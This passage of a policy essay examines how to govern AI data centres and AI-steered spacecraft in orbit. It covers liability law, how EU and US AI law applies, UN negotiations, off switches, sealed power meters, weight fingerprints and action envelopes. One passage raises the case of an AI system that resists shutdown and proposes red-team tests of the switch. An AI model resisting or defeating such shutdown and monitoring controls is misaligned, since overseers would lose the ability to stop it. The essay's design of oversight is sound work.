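D can claim the whole sum from A or B, which then share the cost equally because nobody can establish how far each was at fault. The equal split applies only to compensation owed to a third country, so it doesn't cover claims between A and B. It would help C only if C could prove that A or B was at fault.

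A satellite with a simpler system would be easier to judge. If it had to move whenever the collision risk passed a fixed threshold, investigators could recalculate the risk from tracking data and check whether it should have moved. Investigators could see from a neural network's log what data went in and which manoeuvre came out. Running the network again might reproduce the manoeuvre, but it wouldn't show that a careful operator would have used different software. A may also never see the log. The convention does not give the claimant a right to the other operator's records, and investigators can't collect the wreckage.

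The working group sees a deeper difficulty, which is that the fault might lie in the AI's programming, testing or deployment rather than in the behaviour of the state or the people it is responsible for. But people do the programming, testing and deployment. If B's operator skipped tests, ignored a warning or failed to share the satellite's planned path, A might prove fault without knowing why the network made the satellite descend. A's proof would fail in the narrower case where both operators took reasonable care and the software still produced a bad manoeuvre. That case could be common, though, because there is no agreed standard of care for this kind of software, so an operator can plausibly claim that it took reasonable care.

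The case is harder still if B's operator bought its software from a company in country E, because the mistake may have been the developer's. E is not a launching state merely because one of its companies wrote the code, and it is unclear whether B is responsible for a foreign supplier. Fault is already a complex question when many organisations help to operate a satellite, and Azcárate Ortega thinks that having a separate company run the AI would make it less clear.

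Even a strong claim might not bring A any money. A generally has one year to present it through diplomats. If the two sides don't settle within another year, either can ask for a three-member commission, but its decision is only a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound by it.

Under a 1910 convention on collisions between ships, each owner bears its own loss if the cause remains in doubt. The legal result is the same in orbit, although investigators at sea can often question a crew or recover a wreck. AI is opaque on Earth too. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, allow courts to order companies to disclose evidence, and let judges presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules compensate only individuals, so a satellite company could not use them,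 but a space treaty could adopt the same methods.

The convention fits digital harm less well. The launching state is absolutely liable for damage "caused by its space object on the surface of the Earth". No tribunal has decided whether those words cover hacking, such as an AI agent on a satellite breaking into a hospital's computers and causing patients to die. If they do, the United States would owe compensation for an attack from an American satellite, although it would not normally owe any for the same attack from Texas. The working group suggests that the convention may apply only when the AI controls a spacecraft and causes physical damage.

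### What AI law reaches in orbit

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign companies when the output of their AI systems is used in the EU. A chatbot that answers customers in Berlin therefore falls under the Act whether its chips are in Frankfurt, Texas or low Earth orbit.

The Act applies much less to steering spacecraft. Its strictest rules for permitted uses, most of which don't apply yet, cover a list of high-risk purposes that includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply. Spacecraft are not on the list. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military purposes or developed solely for scientific research, which would probably exclude military satellites and many planetary rovers. If a Japanese company's software only steers the company's own satellite, it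 is doubtful that its output is used in the EU.

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025 that would address some of these issues. It covers collisions and debris, cybersecurity, and the environmental effects of space activities, and would also bind foreign operators that sell space services or data in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. Under the Commission's draft, the rules would apply from 2030, two years after Starmind's first satellites could fly.

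In the United States, the first laws on the most powerful AI models came from the states. California's, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

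These laws apply to the developer, so a Californian company could not escape them by moving its chips into orbit. But they might not cover a company that only runs somebody else's model. A satellite operator that downloads an open model and puts it in charge of a spacecraft does not become a developer just by installing it, and the original developer may not know that its model is in space.

Space law and AI law together cover an orbital data centre fairly well as long as the AI is only a payload. Space law covers the satellite, and AI law covers the service it provides. Coverage is weakest when the AI steers the satellite, because the space treaties make a state responsible for the result but set no standards for the software, and the standards in AI laws are mostly for other uses. This gap affects ordinary collision-avoidance software and would also affect a general-purpose model controlling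 a satellite.

### Two sets of proposals, mostly borrowed

A working group of the International Institute of Space Law proposes a new liability system, though its report is not the Institute's formal position. Operators would be strictly liable, so a victim would have to prove only that an incident occurred and caused the damage. The model is the Montreal Convention, which governs airlines' liability to passengers. Operators would also have to carry insurance, as in a shipping treaty on hazardous cargo, and an international fund would pay for damage beyond the insurance, as one does for oil spills from tankers.

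Strict liability suits passengers and people on the ground, who did nothing to cause the accident. It works less well when two moving satellites hit each other. In the example above, B would owe A $40 million and A would owe B $10 million, so each would pay for the other's loss. The proposal would at least compensate C, which had no part in the collision. For A and B, compulsory insurance on their own satellites might be simpler.

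Such a system could also take a long time to build. Governments adopted the shipping treaty on hazardous cargo in 1996, and it had still not entered into force at the end of 2025.

Some of the group's other recommendations need no treaty. It wants lawmakers to state explicitly that AI software is a component of a space object, which would help to settle whether the Liability Convention covers it. It also recommends that when a satellite is transferred to a new operator in orbit, that operator should take on liability for its AI. Finally, it wants contracts to require suppliers to test their software and to divide the risks clearly between operators and developers. In some of the existing software contracts the report uses as examples, the seller accepts no liability for what its AI produces, so a satellite company that bought steering software on those terms would carry nearly all the risk.

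UNOOSA's more modest 2025 brief recommends that governments consider adopting a code of practice that would mandate explanations and records in proportion to the risk, human oversight suited to the mission, and guaranteed fail-safe behaviour for critical functions. It recommends only that they promote safety cases and incident reports, so a government could adopt the mandatory part of the code and still let an operator launch without a safety case.

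Explanations and records would help in the collision case. UNOOSA asks companies to build in decision logs and displays that show operators how the AI reached a decision. If A's and B's satellites had kept such logs, and their operators had to share them after an accident, a commission could examine them. The brief doesn't require operators to share them with the other side.

Almost every element of the code has already been used on Earth. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Aviation has long relied on incident reports, and the EU's AI Act already requires record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. The main exception is safe mode, which spacecraft engineers were using decades before anyone proposed a code for AI. This supports the view that the tools are the same in space as on Earth,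 although regulators on Earth can often inspect the machine afterwards to check compliance.

### The UN space committee in 2026

The obvious place to negotiate such a code is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which now has 110 member states. According to the International Institute of Space Law, the working group presented its ideas to the committee's Legal Subcommittee in May 2025 and submitted a paper to the full committee in June. The group wants the subcommittee to set up its own working group on AI governance in space.

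That had not happened when the subcommittee met in April 2026. UNOOSA's schedule lists working groups on the status of the space treaties and on the use of space resources, but none on AI. One delegation also opposed new treaties. According to the United Nations' automatically generated *Outer Space* transcript, it said that the current legal framework is effective and that "we do not need further legally binding agreements". The delegation was willing to discuss non-binding principles, the form UNOOSA's code would probably take.

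The full committee met in June, and none of the report headings or paper titles in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) mentions AI governance. Chile and several astronomy organisations submitted a paper on how governments should authorise very large constellations and "other novel space infrastructures". Spain held a side event on how orbital data centres affect dark and quiet skies. Azcárate Ortega likewise said in July that states had held little dedicated discussion of AI in space.

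The committee is struggling with more basic business. Martinez (2026) describes in *COPUOS at a turning point* a session cut by a day because the UN is short of money. Every decision needs consensus, and delegates could not agree whether documents should use the term "developing countries". They failed to adopt a report, which left the committee without an agreed agenda for 2027. Italy, which holds the chair, was to seek an agreement at the General Assembly in October.

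The lack of money also affects the existing treaties. Martinez writes that UNOOSA is struggling to keep the registration records of space objects up to date. Other countries use those records to find out which government has jurisdiction over a satellite.

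## Which differences would change the design of policy?

Existing law makes someone responsible for nearly every satellite but largely leaves open what they must build, test or report. Suppose regulators have good rules for AI on the ground and want to extend them to orbit. A difference between the ground and orbit matters for policy design only if it would lead competent regulators to write a different rule.

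### Rules that can stay as they are

Model evaluations can stay almost unchanged. Evaluators run a model to find out whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The same weights give practically the same answers on the ground and in orbit, so evaluators can finish this work before anyone uploads the model. If the model will command a spacecraft, they should also test it with simulated thrusters and delayed signals. This extra testing isn't unique to space, since a model that will run a chemical plant also needs testing in a simulated plant.

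Incident reporting rules would not need to change either. The deadlines in California and New York run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a slow signal does not make them impossible to meet. The Sun could block news of an incident near Mars for up to 16 days, and a warning of imminent danger would then come too late, but rewording the law would not help. Developers' duties would still apply, because they depend on where the company does business, and the company remains on Earth.

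Other rules depend on facts that no longer hold:

| Rule on the ground | What it relies on | 500 km up | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model before release | evaluators can run it | works | works | works |
| Report serious incidents | the operator finds out | works | works | works, sometimes weeks late |
| Hold the developer responsible | the developer is on Earth | works | works | works |
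| Inspect the site | an inspector can travel there | fails | fails | fails |
| Cut the power by hand | someone is on site | fails | only with a crew | only with a crew |
| Order new safety hardware | a technician can install it | fails until replacement | fails until replacement | fails until replacement |
| Approve each risky action | the answer arrives in time | works for slow, rare decisions | works for slow, rare decisions | works only if the action can wait |
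| Refuse a local building permit | a local authority controls the site | fails | fails | fails |

Most of the rules that fail in space fail within the first 500 km. The rules on inspection and hardware already fail in low Earth orbit. Going on to Mars changes the rule on approvals and delays incident reports. If regulators wait for deep-space missions before writing special rules, they will be too late.

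### Controls that must be on board at launch

Operators can still change a satellite's software after launch. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, describe SateLight, an update system they tested on a Chinese satellite, BUPT-2. It sends only the differences between the old and new programs, and it can restore the old version if the new one causes trouble. It cut transmission time for updates by 57% on average, and all the updates installed correctly. Regulators can therefore add a software requirement such as a decision log after launch, but if they forget to require hardware such as a separate power switch, they have to wait for the next satellite.

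Somebody has to check each design before launch, because a written requirement is not enough. The ITU had to remind satellite operators of the treaty rule on radio off switches, because designers may not have been including the switch systematically. For AI chips, the check should cover what the switch is connected to as well as whether it exists. Guidance for amateur satellites from the IARU (2019), the international union of radio amateurs, recommends that the command to turn off the transmitter work independently of every other system on board. American law, under the eCFR's *Space station* rule, also requires these satellites to be able to stop transmitting whenever the FCC orders it, although this applies only to the radio.

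Offshore drilling has closer precedents, because much of the equipment sits on the seabed where no technician can go. In April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves about 1,500 m down, was supposed to seal the well automatically if it lost power and contact with the rig. It failed, and remote-controlled submersibles couldn't make it work in the following days. Investigators later found a miswired valve in one of the preventer's two control units and a drained battery in the other. Oil flowed for nearly three months. American regulators then required independent checks of blowout preventers and tests of their automatic systems.

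Rockets offer another precedent. Large rockets launched from the United States generally have to carry a system that can destroy them if they stray towards people. On many modern rockets, an onboard computer triggers this system automatically, within limits that people set before launch. During Starship's first full test flight in April 2023, the system fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX had to improve the system and test it again before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed another flight.

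These cases suggest that regulators should ask for a lot of tests. If a switch works in all of *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

*3/n*

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a power switch fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Running that many trials on a single Mars rover would be expensive. A company with 1,000 identical satellites could switch each one's chips off and on once a month and collect 12,000 trials a year, with each trial interrupting computing for a few minutes. These trials would find drained batteries and bad wiring. They would not show whether the switch works against an AI system that resists being shut down, so testers should also let a capable model try to defeat the switch on a copy of the satellite on the ground.

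### Inspecting a machine nobody can visit

Inspectors who cannot enter a data centre have to rely on telemetry, and they need a reason to trust it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar problem between visits to nuclear plants. It leaves seals and cameras behind, some of which send authenticated data to its headquarters. The host country can still interfere with this equipment, as Iran did in June 2022 when it removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

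Once a satellite is in orbit, nobody can go up and remove a monitoring device by hand. Suppose that before launch an inspector watches technicians fit a meter to the power cable that serves the AI chips, checks that no other cable serves them, and seals the compartment. The meter contains a secret key that neither the company nor the AI can read. Every hour, the meter uses this key to sign a timestamped reading of the chips' power use, and the satellite sends the signed reading to Earth. A forged reading would fail the signature check, and regulators could treat a missing one as a warning.

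On the ground, a dishonest owner would have years to look for a way around this meter, perhaps by running another cable. In orbit, the owner could tamper with it only through software or with a repair robot. A sealed meter may therefore be more trustworthy in orbit than on the ground, even though inspectors can't reach it there. It is most vulnerable before launch, when the satellite passes through factories and warehouses, so inspectors would have to guard the satellite during that period or check the seals again at the launchpad.

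Regulators can't tell from a power meter what the chips are doing. They could learn more from a hardware-enabled mechanism that reports a fingerprint of the weights on each chip, a short number computed from those weights. If the fingerprint matched that of the model evaluators had tested, regulators would know that the company had not replaced the model. They would need this check more in space than on the ground, because the company can change the model by radio and they can't send anyone to look. But the mechanism has to resist hackers, and it would need at least as much testing as the power switch.

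### Counting satellites and measuring their power

Some kinds of supervision are easier in orbit. A smuggler can hide thousands of chips in a warehouse, but launches are conspicuous, and radar and telescopes can follow any satellite big enough to hold a large amount of computing hardware. The FCC (2026) also adopted rules in July that require satellite operators to share tracking data.

Outsiders can estimate how much computing a satellite can do from the size of its solar panels. Sunlight near Earth carries 1,361 watts per square metre, and very good solar cells turn about 30% of it into electricity. A satellite with 100 square metres of panels therefore gets at most

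*100 × 1,361 × 0.30 ≈ 41,000 watts*

An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of memory, networking and other equipment. The 30% figure favours the satellite. Forethought calculates that the newest Starlink design gets 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square metres, or 196 watts per square metre.

| Solar panels (100 m²) | Power | H100s, chips alone | H100s with supporting equipment |
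|---|---|---|---|
| 30% efficient | 41 kW | 58 | 29 |
| Like the newest Starlink | 20 kW | 28 | 14 |

The satellite could train a large model only very slowly. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 29 of them would need more than 270 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law applies. A thousand such satellites could do it in about 100 days if the links between them were fast enough. An observer could therefore rule out secret training on one satellite, but not on a large constellation that flies in close formation and has fast laser links.

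The estimate is better for power than for the number of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*, Google launched a test satellite in October with four of its TPUs and 1,000 watts of solar power. Someone who assumed 1,400 watts per chip would have concluded that it couldn't run even one. Forethought expects each new generation of chips to do five to ten times as much work per watt, so regulators who set a limit in kilowatts would have to lower it every few years to keep the same limit on computing.

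Regulators also can't tell from a satellite's solar panels what its computing is for. Starcloud has said it will be the first company to mine Bitcoin in space, and from the ground a satellite mining Bitcoin would look much like one running an AI agent. Regulators could still use the panels to catch false reports. If an operator reported 20 kilowatts of AI chips on a satellite with 600 square metres of panels, which could power far more, regulators would have reason to investigate that satellite first.

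### Are model weights safer in orbit?

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Forethought thinks weights would be considerably harder to steal in orbit, because no employee, cleaner or visitor can reach the servers. It cites a security framework from the research organisation RAND that lists insiders and physical access among the hardest threats to counter. Builders could also leave out docking ports and removable storage, so that even a visiting spacecraft would have trouble copying anything.

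Someone stealing an AI model from a satellite would have to send it over the satellite's communication links, and regulators could limit how fast data leave the AI chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. Copying it would take 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which would give someone a chance to notice. The slower rate would still be enough to send text to about 6,000 users at once, but not video. Companies can also limit outgoing data on the ground, but a thief there might carry the model out on a disk.

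A developer that runs its model on satellites will usually also have a copy of the weights on Earth. If training stays on the ground, as seems likely at first, a thief can ignore the satellites and attack the training centre. Forethought suggests launching satellites without weights, then either uploading the weights over an encrypted link or training the model in orbit. Uploading protects the weights from thieves in the satellite factory but leaves the copy at the training centre. Only training in orbit could remove every copy from Earth, and the developer would then have trouble studying or correcting its own model. Regulators therefore have little reason to relax the security rules for a developer that moves some of its work into orbit.

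### When to approve a range of actions instead of each action

If a machine must wait for permission before every step, communication delay limits how many steps it can take in a day. Even if someone on Earth always answered at once, a rover on Mars could request permission at most 32 times per Martian day when Mars is farthest from Earth. A lunar rover with a total delay of 40 seconds could do so 2,160 times in 24 hours. A mine on Mars would soon need more than 32 decisions a day, so its regulators would have to approve an action envelope, a range of actions its machines could take without further approval.

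The speed of events matters more than the signal delay, especially close to Earth, but a regulator may want a simple default based on delay. A signal takes 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, about 10 seconds for telescopes 1.5 million km away, and at least six minutes for Mars. A threshold anywhere between 15 seconds and five minutes would therefore sort almost every planned mission the same way. Below the threshold, operators would need approval for each risky action unless they could show that an event, such as a possible collision, was happening too fast for them to wait. Above it, they could act within a pre-approved envelope for most things but would still have to ask about any dangerous action that could wait.

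Missile submarines, which can be out of contact for long periods, provide two models. Each British submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The navy destroys the letters unopened when a new prime minister takes office, so this system resembles an action envelope that expires. American crews reportedly need a code from outside the submarine before they can fire, which resembles requiring a machine to get permission for its most dangerous action, however long it has been out of contact.

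For AI, regulators could combine the two. An autonomous mining craft could have an approved envelope for drilling and avoiding collisions, with an expiry date, and would need a signed code before it approached a crewed station. A machine's envelope should be narrower than an officer's, because regulators shouldn't count on a machine to decide, as an officer can, that its orders don't fit the situation. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Vasili Arkhipov is said to have talked the captain of a Soviet submarine out of firing a nuclear torpedo while they were out of contact with Moscow.

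### Launchpad governance

Most of these controls depend on a government that can refuse to let a satellite launch. Leicht calls this "launchpad governance". A developer on the ground deals with many authorities, for example to get a building permit from a county and electricity under a state's rules, while a developer in orbit needs a few federal licences and a place on a rocket.

Cities and counties would lose the most. Forethought cites an industry estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed over $98 billion of American data-centre projects by mid-2025. Part of this loss is harmless, because a town doesn't need to control the noise and water use of a data centre in orbit. But local fights also give ordinary people a way to influence AI companies, and protesters would find the US Senate much harder to move than a county board. The harms would also shift to people with no local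 authority to complain to, such as astronomers. When the FCC approved Starmind, it found that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

If data centres moved to space, US states would keep more leverage over AI developers than Leicht's account suggests, because California can enforce its law on developers with offices or customers in the state. States would lose the additional leverage that comes from controlling a data centre's site. Leicht expects their remaining leverage to weaken too, partly because AI companies will rely on fewer customers, but that would also reduce states' leverage over data centres on the ground.

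Other countries could lose bargaining power that some are only now building. Leicht has advised middle powers to host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI. Their best argument, that they can get chips running quickly, would be much weaker if companies could launch satellites instead. He suggests they build spaceports. Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia all have room to launch north or south over the sea, which suits dawn-dusk orbits. Poorer countries have fewer options. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that during the conflict between Iran and the United States, satellite companies stopped selling pictures of the region under pressure from the American government. A country that rented its computing from the same companies could lose it in the same way. The article calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centres until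 there are international rules. The UN committee cannot agree on its own agenda, so such a pause could last indefinitely.

#### Do the agencies have the right powers?

The FAA's cap of 145 Starship launches a year already limits orbital computing, although the agency adopted it for other reasons. Forethought estimates that the cap would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital data centres to matter. The government could ask for something in return for each increase.

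But the agencies that review satellites before launch have little experience of AI, and their powers are poorly suited to regulating it. The FCC's authority comes from radio, but Starmind, as described in SpaceX's application to the FCC, relies mainly on lasers. SpaceX asked to use radio only on terms that forbid it to cause interference and give it no protection from interference by others. A later constellation might need almost no radio. The FAA reviews payloads for risks to public safety, national security and foreign policy, except for aspects that the FCC regulates. The FCC doesn't regulate what a satellite computes, so the FAA's review may be the best existing place for an AI requirement, though the FAA would need help from people who can evaluate models.

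Tokos wants the agencies to form a task force on space communication. That could stop applications from falling between them, but a task force can't use a power that none of its members has. Congress could give one agency the job of approving the AI controls and bar the FAA from licensing a launch without that approval. Leicht worries that the power will otherwise go by accident to whoever runs the FCC or the town of Starbase, Texas, where SpaceX launches its rockets. Starbase has about 500 residents, and its mayor is a SpaceX executive.

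#### A launch company that also develops AI

SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, so the company with the cheapest route to orbit also competes with many of its likely customers. According to Tokos, Amazon's and OneWeb's satellite networks already depend on SpaceX launches, Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX on orbital data centres, and Google has discussed one. SpaceX isn't the only choice, since Google has an agreement with Blue Origin, but Forethought thinks SpaceX's rivals are three to five years behind.

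The advantage could be large. A gigawatt of orbital computing would take about 250 Starship launches carrying up to 150 tonnes each, or up to 37,500 tonnes in total. If launches cost SpaceX $93 per kilogram and it charged rivals $250, a rival would pay up to $5.9 billion more per gigawatt than SpaceX to launch the same equipment. SpaceX could also delay the rival's launches.

Regulators have dealt with companies like SpaceX before. Some American railways favoured particular shippers, so in the late nineteenth century the United States began to require railways to carry all customers' goods on reasonable terms. A similar rule for rockets could require SpaceX to publish its prices and explain delays. The rule also has a safety rationale, because refusing to launch replacements is one of the few ways to limit an orbital AI system without touching it, and this is awkward to use against the owner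 of the rockets. The United States relies on SpaceX to launch astronauts and many military satellites, so grounding its rockets would hurt the government too.

### What the controls would cost

A $50,000 switch and meter would add less than 1% to the cost of the chips in one satellite, which Forethought estimates at about $9 million. Switches that open by mistake could cost far more. The owner of a gigawatt of computing would lose about $256 million worth of hardware each year if faulty switches permanently disconnected 1% of the chips. Engineers could wire two switches in parallel so that the chips keep running if one opens by mistake, but then both would have to open to shut the chips down in an emergency. Regulators should specify acceptable rates for both kinds of failure, opening by mistake and failing to open, and let the builders choose the circuit.

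The political risk is harder to limit, because whoever held the switch would have power even over foreign hospitals and banks that used orbital computing. Leicht points to the Pentagon's recent dispute with Anthropic as evidence that officials can gain a great deal of influence over AI companies through a seemingly unrelated power. A remote switch would give them much more direct control. A law could limit its use to listed emergencies, require a judge to confirm each use within days, and make the government compensate customers for an unjustified shutdown. Legislators could add these limits later, since they don't need special hardware, but it would be wiser to set them before officials get used to having the switch.

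Regulators could also write rules for machines that nobody ever builds. Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026) notes that SpaceX has warned investors that orbital AI computing is unproven and may never make money. If no satellites fly, nobody has to buy a switch, and only the regulators' time is wasted. A detailed rule that fits the wrong machine is a greater risk. For example, requiring a switch on every satellite would make little sense for the large station that Starcloud hopes to assemble. A better rule would require the AI chips to lose power within a set time after a shutdown command, and within a set time after losing contact, whatever the software on them does.

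### What to require now and what can wait

The FCC's approval of Starmind is staged, because SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it can go above 600 km, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). Rules for AI could have similar triggers. Hardware requirements have to come first, because operators can meet most other requirements later, by radio or on paper.

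| Requirement | When it should apply |
|---|---|
| Power switch for the AI chips that works without the AI or the flight computer | before launch, for any satellite with more than 100 kW of AI computing |
| Sealed power meter with its own key | the same |
| Independent tests of the switch and meter | the same |
| Public record of each satellite's chips and panel area | now, for every satellite with AI chips |
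| Fingerprints of the models in use | once an operator has 20 MW in orbit, with support for them built into the chips from the start |
| Limits on outgoing data | once a satellite carries weights that the developer keeps secret |
| Approved action envelope | before a general-purpose model commands any spacecraft |
| Equal access to launches | once rivals depend on one company for most of their computing satellites |

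The thresholds are illustrative. The 100-kilowatt limit would exempt experiments like Starcloud-1 but cover SpaceX's first design, which has 120 kilowatts for computing. The FCC is already considering a separate licence for experiments in space, which could make this kind of exemption easier to administer. Twenty megawatts is slightly less than Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s would need, including supporting equipment.

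SpaceX could reach the 20-megawatt trigger with about 170 of its first satellites. At 30 satellites per rocket, that would take six launches, or perhaps a week if Starship ever flies daily. Regulators therefore have to write the rules that apply after the trigger before any company reaches it, even if they enforce them only afterwards.

The hardware rules have an even earlier deadline. To keep its licence, SpaceX must have 100,000 satellites working by November 2035. At 120 kilowatts each, they would provide 12 gigawatts of computing. If regulators did not require a separate switch until 2035, some of those satellites would run without one until about 2040.
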